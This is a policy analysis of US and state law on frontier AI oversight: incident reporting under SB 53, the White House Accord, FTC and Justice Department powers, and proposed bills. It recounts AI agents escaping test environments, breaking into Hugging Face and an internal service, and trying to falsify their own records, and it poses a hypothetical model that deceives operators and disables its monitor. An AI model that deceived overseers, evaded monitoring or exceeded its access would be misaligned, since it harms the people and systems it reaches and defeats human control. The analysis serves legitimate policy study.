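SB 53 did not lead to an official report of the Hugging Face intrusion. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. Most of the law's incident categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and nobody had died or been hurt.

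Even if no one is injured, the law requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around safety controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI could have argued that its agents were in an evaluation with their safeguards turned down. But the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had also tried to falsify their own records. Some of the earlier activity took place in training runs, which are not evaluations. California had at least a plausible argument that OpenAI should have filed a report.

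OpenAI afterwards asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Monitoring would help the company notice an escape, but the state would learn of it only if legislators also broadened the definition of an incident.

California law allows the state's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general to send incident reports to the federal government after they consider the risks to trade secrets and national security. CalMatters (2025) reported that people cannot obtain these reports through public records requests, although the Office of Emergency Services will publish its own report on incidents starting in 2027.

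Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, but the law gives no official the power to halt a training run. It is hard to tell how strictly California will enforce the law. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

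New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws and California's as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's usual 15 days. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, because a shorter deadline helps only if the law counts an escape as an incident.

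These laws may not last in their present form, because the Trump administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws. The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force announced in October 2026, is reviewing how developers should notify the government of incidents.

### The case for leaving this stage alone

Developers have to be able to run dangerous tests. OpenAI turned off safeguards in July to find out how capable its models were. If every escape brought a fine, a cautious manager might order fewer such tests or look less closely at the results. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were aware their account might similarly discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this had influenced their editing. A reporting law could reduce the problem by protecting companies that report promptly and penalizing only those that hide an incident.

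Secrecy is a stronger objection than it may seem, because foreign spies would have reason to steal reports on where each developer keeps its weights and how it protects them. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it, but its draft rule had companies announce upcoming training runs by email. The Defense Production Act's confidentiality rules restrict what officials may publish but do not keep hackers out. An agency could lower the risk by collecting less, for example by asking about incidents and test results but not the technical details of the defenses.

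The best argument for relying on developers is that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused valuable work in 2026 without an order from any agency. Their engineers understood the systems better than officials did and could act within hours. A regulator that had to approve each training run would slow down much harmless research to prevent a few accidents.

The companies' record is mixed, though. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service, and the intrusion followed within the week. KQED cited a Future of Life Institute assessment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause if their models approached certain limits. A company that stops also bears all the resulting losses while its rivals keep training. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped,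 according to KQED, so nobody outside the other laboratories knows whether they have had similar incidents or how they responded.

The objections to government approval of training runs are therefore much stronger than those to incident reports. A report would have given someone outside OpenAI a chance to question the company's June 27 decision to continue, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, without requiring the company to stop.

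## Whether existing law and self-policing are enough

The Trump administration opposes a new AI regulator. It wants developers to police themselves, and it expects agencies and courts to deal with any harm under long-standing federal and state laws. Those laws are broader than many critics acknowledge, but most apply only after someone has been hurt or a crime is under way.

### The case against a new regulator

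In December 2025 President Trump signed the White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he accused his predecessor of trying "to paralyze this industry." In March 2026 his advisers followed it with a framework for Congress, which they asked not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. Under this framework, agencies that already supervise medicine, finance or transport would handle AI in their own fields, and industry would lead on technical standards. Congress would also override many state AI laws, probably including the reporting duties that California, New York and Illinois have imposed on frontier developers. The framework had little on catastrophic risk beyond advising that national security agencies should have the technical skill to understand frontier models.

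On September 30, after the summer's escapes, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told CNBC that consumer-protection law, product liability and the Justice Department could deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

General laws have an advantage because they don't depend on a definition of a dangerous model. A rule based on training compute can go out of date within a year or two, but a fraud law still applies when someone commits fraud with a model that nobody had imagined when Congress passed the law. General laws also have many enforcers, so a developer that wins over one agency may still face state attorneys general and private lawsuits.

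An agency that regulated only AI would deal with the same few companies every day and depend on them for information and experienced staff. Critics fear that it would come to serve those companies, a problem known as regulatory capture. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of stoking fear to win rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor and longtime opponent of monopolies who is not an ally of the administration, also distrusts a special regulator. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argued that AI companies wanted one to escape ordinary law. She listed the override of state laws, which the administration supports, as another way to escape it.

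Another objection to new rules is competition with China. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). If American laboratories had to wait for approvals and Chinese ones did not, the most capable models might end up in China, where no US agency can test or restrict them. This is a strong argument against a pause or a slow licensing system, but not against incident reports, which would take a laboratory hardly any time. Moving faster also does nothing to protect the American lead if a developer's security is so weak that China can steal the weights.

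Clayton compared his approach to the early days of aviation, when the government "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time," and to his own time as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Neither comparison supports relying on general law, because both fields have their own rules. Since 1926 federal officials have certified aircraft and licensed pilots before they fly, and since 1933 companies have had to register most securities before selling them to the public. Congress also came to doubt that one agency could both promote an industry and keep it safe, and in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people, it removed promoting air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's mandate.

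### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Vice President JD Vance presented the administration's approach that day as working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

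The Accord describes four layers of oversight, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that the models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways."
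2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and oversees the repairs.

The first layer covers loss of control during training, which the June 2 executive order left out. The signatories had reason to include it, because Meta had by then joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing an incident in which a model got out of its test environment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

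The arrangement resembles the auditing of public companies, which Clayton oversaw at the SEC. But financial auditors work under a law that Congress tightened in 2002, after Enron collapsed soon after a leading firm had approved its accounts. A federal board now inspects auditors of public companies, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The Accord has no comparable inspections or penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and method. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the four layers include no duty to tell the government or the public what it finds.

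Nobody can sue to enforce the Accord itself. Trump called it "morally binding." Its text says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, called the commitments "laughably toothless" in an NPR interview (WBOI, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*, 2026).

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. After officials met company leaders in early December, the White House said the companies would have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The board committees are to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to learn whether the auditor found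 any problems or whether the company acted on them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

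It is unclear whether the State and Commerce departments are in the group. Leaving out Commerce would be odd, since it contains both BIS and CAISI. Bessent's membership at least connects the group to the dialogue he leads with China.

The force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI, examine existing laws and recommend what the government should do. If the period began on October 4, its report is due on February 1, 2027, about a month after a new Congress with Democratic majorities takes office. Under its charter, the force must also prevent overregulation.

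The task force has no enforcement powers of its own. Clayton's main post gives him authority over intelligence agencies, which work mostly on foreign matters and face strict limits on collecting information about Americans. He cannot subpoena a laboratory, though Ferguson's commission can. The group's practical power over developers therefore depends mainly on what its members' agencies are willing to do.

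The Super Intelligence Force's most useful work so far concerns how agencies learn of AI failures. By October 16 it had told laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility," according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The next day Clayton said that the government had to be "the cop on the beat" and cited a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reported that the force was considering mandatory reporting for developers.

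On November 12, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The members also discussed how to let banks, power companies and other critical businesses report cyberattacks without fear of legal trouble. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that AI companies had often disclosed escapes by their systems weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. It added that a 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

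Clayton's interest in mandatory reporting seems to conflict with his claim that existing law is enough. The two may be compatible if an agency on the force already has the power to demand the reports, as the Federal Trade Commission probably does.

The administration also has to decide what "super intelligence" means. Trump's September 29 order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gave his science adviser until November 28 to propose a legal definition. The adviser had to submit it only to the president, and no text appears to have been made public by early December. For now the term covers everything federal law already calls artificial intelligence, including simple systems that recommend films, so it is too broad to identify the models that could cause a catastrophe. In late November Trump said the SEC would soon make the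 term mandatory, but The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reported that a binding rule could face a free-speech challenge.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a 1914 statute that, as amended, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

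The law against deception could give the Accord some legal force. A company that publicly promised to hire an independent auditor and then didn't might have misled customers who relied on the promise. The FTC has used this theory for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It would work best on concrete promises, because a company accused of breaking a vague one could dispute what a word like "robust" requires.

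The FTC's authority over unfair practices covers more, because it does not depend on a company having made a promise. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a judgment against a website that let users create and send checks without properly verifying that they owned the accounts. Fraudsters used the site to draw on other people's money, and the court held the company responsible for harm to people who had never been its customers. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), another appeals court let the FTC sue a hotel chain whose poor computer security had exposed guests' card details to hackers.

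An FTC case against a developer that released a model with careless safeguards would somewhat resemble *Neovi*, and a case against one that failed to contain its agents would somewhat resemble *Wyndham*. No court has applied either decision to a catastrophic risk. The FTC would have to show that the injury fell on consumers and that it was likely, which is hard to show for an event that has never happened. Since *Loper Bright*, the agency could not expect a judge to defer to its reading of the statute.

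The FTC's remedies for a first offense are also modest. It can order a company to change its practices, and each later violation of the order can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the commission's main authority to sue does not let it recover money for victims, so a first-time offender often pays nothing. Orders must also be specific. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" security program because it did not explain what the laboratory had to do. An order to keep an AI agent contained could be thrown out for the same reason, since engineers have not agreed on how to do it.

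The FTC could use two of its powers before anyone is hurt. It can ask a court to stop a company that is "about to violate" the law, which might in principle allow it to halt a reckless deployment or even a training run. That would be a bold use of the statute, and the FTC would need to learn of the danger first. It can also order companies to file "annual or special" reports on their business, whether or not it suspects them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions to children. A similar order could require frontier developers to report every model escape in the past year. Such an order would have a firmer legal basis than reviving the Defense Production Act surveys, because the FTC's power does not depend on military need.

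On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed to the Associated Press that it was investigating companies including OpenAI and Anthropic over the risks their products could pose to consumers. Khan doubts that the inquiry is serious, given that the president was having private lunches with the executives under investigation. She led the agency under a rival administration and has an interest in that view, but the FTC's recent record partly supports her. In 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, the FTC acted against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, it canceled the order, citing the president's AI Action Plan. The original case rested on the idea that a company can be liable for supplying a tool that others will misuse. The FTC would need much the same argument to act against a developer whose model helped someone build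 a weapon.

### The Justice Department

The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5, 2026, under a memorandum dated October 13. Novak reports in *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This* that Attorney General Todd Blanche put department officials Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss in charge. The task force also includes representatives of the FBI and the National Security Division.

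The task force will coordinate the department's civil and criminal cases, recommend priorities and write guidance on prosecuting AI crimes. It will also take over the work of a group formed in January 2026, under the president's December order, to challenge state AI laws in court, including laws meant to prevent people from misusing AI.

According to the memorandum, as quoted in The National Law Review (2026), the task force focuses on misuse by foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The last group could include a developer that broke the law, but the task force adds coordination without creating new crimes. At its request, prosecutors must notify it before opening a case involving AI and again before bringing charges. The National Law Review warned that this could slow investigations.

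Existing criminal law is strong against a person who plans mass harm. Federal law makes it a crime to develop or acquire a biological weapon, or to attempt or conspire to do so, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Agents can therefore arrest a plotter long before an attack. The law applies whether the plotter learned the method from a model or a textbook.

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is harder to apply to an escaped agent, because it generally requires someone to access a computer *intentionally* without permission. A company can be guilty through its employees, but OpenAI's staff appear to have believed that their test was isolated. Clayton's statement that "if your product does that, you are responsible" is therefore hard to support under criminal law, though it may be right in a civil suit. The criminal case gets somewhat stronger with each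 incident. If managers know that their agents keep breaking into other people's computers and run them again without better containment, a prosecutor could argue that they intended the next break-in or deliberately avoided learning of it.

### The Pentagon as a customer

An agency can refuse to buy a developer's software or set conditions on the purchase. It could require the developer to protect its model weights against foreign spies, submit to government testing and report model escapes. The developer can turn down the contract, but the largest American developers all want government business. The agency doesn't need a new statute to set these conditions, and it doesn't have to prove that anyone has been harmed.

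In 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power to press Anthropic to loosen limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million and did not allow the military to use the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. When the company refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk," and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

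Congress wrote the supply-chain statutes with foreign sabotage in mind. The one that covers military systems defines the risk as an adversary tampering with a product to spy on the system or disrupt it. The Defense Department can then exclude the supplier from sensitive contracts and keep other contractors from using its product in them. The government argued that Anthropic might alter or disable its models during a military operation it disapproved of. Anthropic replied that it was an American company in an open disagreement over contract terms, and that the government was punishing it for its views. Defense Secretary Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply the model on his terms, which suggests he thought the product valuable as well as risky.

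Anthropic filed two lawsuits in March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes that courts review separately. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures challenged in one suit, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for protected speech. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation made under the other statute while it considered the case. Anthropic could then work with civilian agencies but was still excluded from Pentagon contracts. These preliminary rulings did not settle whether the government may treat a domestic supplier's safety restrictions as a supply-chain risk.

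The government punished a developer here for restricting the use of its models more than its customer wanted. A different defense secretary could use the same leverage to demand better safeguards, but the statutes do not require this, and a contract binds only as long as both sides want the deal. Other developers also now know that they can lose federal business by limiting how their models are used.

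### Power before and after the harm

Applied to the four test situations, these laws give the government much more power to punish than to prevent:

| Situation | After the harm | Before the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state steals a model's weights | Prosecutors can charge the thief; the FTC can act if the developer lied about its security | The Pentagon can require better security from its suppliers |
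| A foreign user reaches a dangerous model | Prosecutors can charge the user but may never arrest them | The FTC could try to order stronger safeguards |
| An American prepares mass harm | Prosecutors can seek very long sentences | The FBI can arrest the plotter if it learns of the plot in time |
| A model escapes during its developer's own tests | Victims can sue; criminal charges need proof of intent | The developer can stop the test; the FTC could demand reports and perhaps seek a court order |

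The Justice Department can prosecute people who steal AI secrets if it can arrest them. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files on the company's AI computing systems while working with Chinese technology firms. The conviction may deter other insiders, but probably not foreign intelligence services.

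Existing law works best when the plotter is an American using a model in the United States, but even then the government may not learn of the plot. Much of the plotting may take place in private conversations with the model, and no general federal law requires the developer to report a suspicious customer. If the developer's filters miss those conversations, or if the developer has published the model's weights and cannot see how people use them, the FBI has to find the plotter in some other way.

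The FTC plausibly has the power to act when a model escapes during testing, but that power is untested, and the agency would usually act too late. The Accord is better suited to this situation than any of the statutes, but it lets the company ignore its own auditor.

Even Khan, who thinks enforcers should use existing law much more aggressively, does not consider it enough. Khan argued in *Slippery slop* that Congress should also consider mandatory testing of advanced systems and independent supervision.

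### Whether liability deters in advance

Defenders of existing law can reply that punishment also helps prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid it. Car makers test their brakes partly because juries award large sums when brakes fail. Liability also leaves safety decisions to the people who know most about the system, and it does not require an official to predict how a model will fail.

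This argument is a good one when applied to ordinary harms. Most liability law comes from the states, and private victims enforce it, so it works even if a federal agency is short of staff or unwilling to act. How it applies to AI is somewhat uncertain, because a developer can deny that a model is a "product" or blame the criminal who misused it. But Khan noted that several judges have let such cases against AI companies go forward.

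The argument weakens as the possible damage grows, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, estimated the pandemic's cost to the United States at the figure in their title. Suppose a model could help cause a disaster on that scale, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. A precaution would cut the yearly chance of the disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%, a reduction of 0.001:

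Value to the country: 0.001 × $16 trillion = $16 billion a year

Value to the company: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

If the precaution costs $5 billion a year, it is worth it for the country, but a company that looks only at its own losses will not pay for it. The company has even less reason to pay if it expects to escape blame, as it might if nobody could trace a pathogen back to a conversation with its model. Executives also care about their reputations and their own lives, which gives them more reason to pay, though those who think they are in a race may discount these concerns too. If humanity went extinct, no court would be left to award damages.

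Compulsory insurance and larger punitive damages could make liability work better. Since 1957 Congress has required the operators of large nuclear reactors to carry insurance or other financial protection, and it later added a common fund that they all pay into after a serious accident. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposed large punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. A breach like the one at Hugging Face could then cost a developer far more than the repair bill, while the company still existed to pay. Compulsory insurance would need a new statute, and the punitive damages would need courts or legislators to change the usual rules.

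The March framework would move liability law in the opposite direction. It recommended barring states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If Congress adopted that language and courts read it to cover damages, a developer whose careless safeguards helped a terrorist could avoid the state lawsuits that much of the deterrence depends on.

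## Proposals for a new oversight body or a power to block models

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give the government a larger role before a frontier model causes harm. The proposals differ mainly in what an official could do after learning that a model is dangerous: advise the developer, forbid a release, halt a model that is already running, or refuse permission to train it.

To see how the proposals differ, suppose a large American developer trains a model with 5×10²⁶ operations, uses it for its own research from April and plans to sell access from July. In the developer's tests, the model gives a beginner real help with growing a dangerous virus. In May, during ordinary work inside the company, it deceives its operators and switches off the software that monitors it.

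### A testing center with its own statute

The weakest proposal would write CAISI into law without giving it any power over developers. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (June 22, 2026) would establish the center within NIST and authorize $20 million a year, twice its present budget. The center could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. It would close after five years unless Congress renewed it.

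The imagined developer would not have to tell anyone about its model. If it had signed a voluntary agreement, the center could test the model, would probably find the virus problem, and could send its assessment straight to the National Security Council. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, so there would be no government decision to appeal.

One clause could make the center's findings less useful than they are now. It would encourage developers to be candid by barring federal and state agencies from regulating a company's related activities with information the company gave the center. But a bad test result can currently lead BIS to send an export letter, and a developer could argue that the new clause bars BIS from acting on the result. The government might reply that the clause protects only what the company handed over, not what the center learned by testing.

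The center could also keep its evaluations secret. An earlier draft from June 16, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would have required it to publish standards and best practices, but the later text drops that requirement.

The secretary of commerce could, but would not have to, study whether to make the center a separate agency within the department and whether it needs more authority or money. Even as a separate agency, the center would answer to the secretary, and it would get new powers only if Congress passed another law.

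### Mandatory tests at the Energy Department

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D), would make testing compulsory. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an evaluation program for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department has long experience with classified testing because it oversees the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

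A developer must join the program once it takes steps to start a training run, so the imagined developer would join well before April. On request, it would hand over the model's code, training data and weights. Government testers would examine the model themselves for signs of "scheming," which the bill defines as deceiving the people who design or run a system, so they would be concerned with the May incident as well as the virus. The bill also defines loss of control very broadly, to include any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its operators, which could describe many ordinary software errors.

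A developer that refused to take part could not legally release its model and would owe at least $1 million a day. But the department could not reject a model because of its test results, so a developer could release one even if it was officially reported to help people grow viruses. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests, though, so officials might delay a release by claiming that the developer had not finished participating. The bill has no appeal procedure, so the developer would have to contest the claim in court.

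Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called this "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly turn into active regulation. The bill supports that prediction, because it would require the department to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, within 360 days. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The bill provides no new money for this work, and the program would end after seven years.

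By June 2026 the Senate had only referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. That bill is probably S. 2938.

### A veto over release

An older bill would have let an official say no. Mitt Romney and a bipartisan group of senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in December of that year, and it lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, headed by an under secretary whom the Senate had to confirm. The procedure had four main steps:

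1. The developer tests its model with an evaluation designed by the office. It sends the office the results and written notice that it wants to deploy the model.
2. The office may open a review and ask for more material. It compares the model's abilities with a baseline, which is what a person could do toward a weapon or cyberattack without a frontier model.
3. The office finishes the review within 90 days of accepting the notice. It can forbid deployment if the developer has not sufficiently reduced the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.
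4. The office explains any refusal. The developer can submit new material for another 90-day review or appeal to the secretary of commerce, who also has 90 days.

Anyone who knowingly deployed a forbidden model could go to prison for up to ten years.

If the imagined developer gave notice on April 1 and the office accepted it at once, the review would end by late June. The model's help with growing a virus would justify a refusal. The developer might then build a better filter and win approval in the autumn. The May incident would not justify a refusal by itself, because the bill barred the office from requiring tests for any other kind of risk.

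The bill prohibited developers from deploying a model that the office had rejected, but it did not expressly require them to wait for the office's decision. The department could probably have closed this gap with a regulation on timing.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer would need no approval, but the government could step in during an emergency. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Obernolte's office. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Trahan's office, shows that the bill developed from a broader draft that would also have written CAISI into law. In September the bill was pending in the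 House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and by mid-November it had 11 cosponsors.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give bigger companies more duties. The top tier consists of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions make the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that developers in the next tier would need only an audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

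The imagined developer could train, use and sell its model without permission, but it would have to explain in its published framework how it decides on internal use as well as release. It would probably also have to report the May incident, because the bill covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Its verifier would have access to unredacted records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce.

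The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to the federal district court in Washington. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

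The bill defines "imminent" more loosely than the word suggests. An imminent catastrophic risk is any "present or impending catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. A secretary could argue that the risk is present as soon as a model can help make a pathogen, even if nobody has tried to use it that way. A judge might want evidence that someone was about to use it that way. The imagined model's test results would support an order under the secretary's reading but perhaps not under the judge's.

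These orders would become the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent another letter like Lutnick's, because he cited a different ground, the danger of foreign military intelligence getting the models.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give a related power to the secretary of homeland security. According to Crowell & Moring, the secretary could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Under that description, the power would not yet apply to the imagined model, which has not caused such an incident.

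### A new agency

Under a licensing system like the one in the Gladstone plan, the imagined developer would have applied before training began, when nobody could have known about the virus or the deception. A new agency would have had to decide based on the planned amount of computing, the data center's security and the behavior of earlier models. It could attach conditions to the license and test the model during training. A refusal would prevent internal use as well as release, but it would be based on a forecast, and a judge hearing an appeal would have little evidence to check that forecast against.

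Hawley and Blumenthal themselves proposed an independent licensing body in a 2023 framework, two years before their Energy Department bill.

The most drastic current proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. At present, development continues if Congress deadlocks over creating an agency, but under this bill a deadlock would prolong the pause.

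How much the Sanders–Casar bill would ban depends on its definition of superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's list of the criteria includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut the model down. Some existing models would probably qualify if one criterion were enough, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face, but perhaps none would if a model had to meet them all.

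Other supporters of strict rules have not yet introduced bills. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed an independent AI safety agency in a policy framework. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees of AI companies who deploy unauthorized systems.

### What the developers want

Some leading developers have asked for binding rules. In an essay published days before the June 2026 export order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted officials to be able to stop or discourage the release of any model that third-party assessors found unacceptably risky. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions," in a passage that Rozenshtein quotes. His proposal comes closest to the veto in the 2024 Senate bill, but it relies on outside assessors, like the FRONTIER Act's verifiers.

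OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. The company had also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

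Both companies would benefit commercially from some of these rules. A single national law could spare them from following several state laws, and rich companies can pay for lawyers and testers more easily than their smaller rivals. A process with deadlines and appeals would also protect them from another overnight order. Critics have reason to be suspicious, but they can check who would pay for a particular rule. The FRONTIER Act's most expensive duties would apply to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic but not to start-ups. Requiring a license for every model above a fixed compute limit would instead burden more small companies each year as computing gets cheaper.

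### Which designs cover internal use

The five designs would apply differently to the four test situations. The foreign user and the American user share a column because these designs control the model regardless of who uses it.

| Design | Foreign state steals the weights | Foreign or American user plans harm | Model escapes during its developer's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Science center | Advice on security | Voluntary tests | Voluntary tests |
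| Hawley–Blumenthal | Mandatory tests, but no security rules | Mandatory tests, but no veto | Mandatory tests from the start of training, but no power to halt it |
| 2024 Senate bill | Mandatory security standards | Veto before release | No power to halt internal use |
| FRONTIER Act | Security framework; report of a theft | Emergency order | Incident report; emergency order can halt training or internal use |
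| Licensing agency | Security conditions | Refusal or conditions | Refusal or conditions before training |

The 2024 bill had the strongest rules against theft of model weights. Developers would have had to follow cybersecurity standards that the heads of CISA and the NSA helped set. The Hawley–Blumenthal program could make theft slightly easier, because the Energy Department could ask for copies of the weights and would then have to guard them too.

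The 2024 bill covered only models "accessible to users in the United States," so a developer could have sold a dangerous model exclusively abroad without a review. The bill's sponsors may not have intended this exception.

The proposals differ most clearly in how they treat a company's internal use of its own models. Both Senate bills define deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a company could keep using a dangerous model in its own research indefinitely, though Energy Department testers could examine it. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order the company to stop. Senator Mark Warner's draft SAFE AI Act would go further in one respect, because its government tests would come before internal use began.

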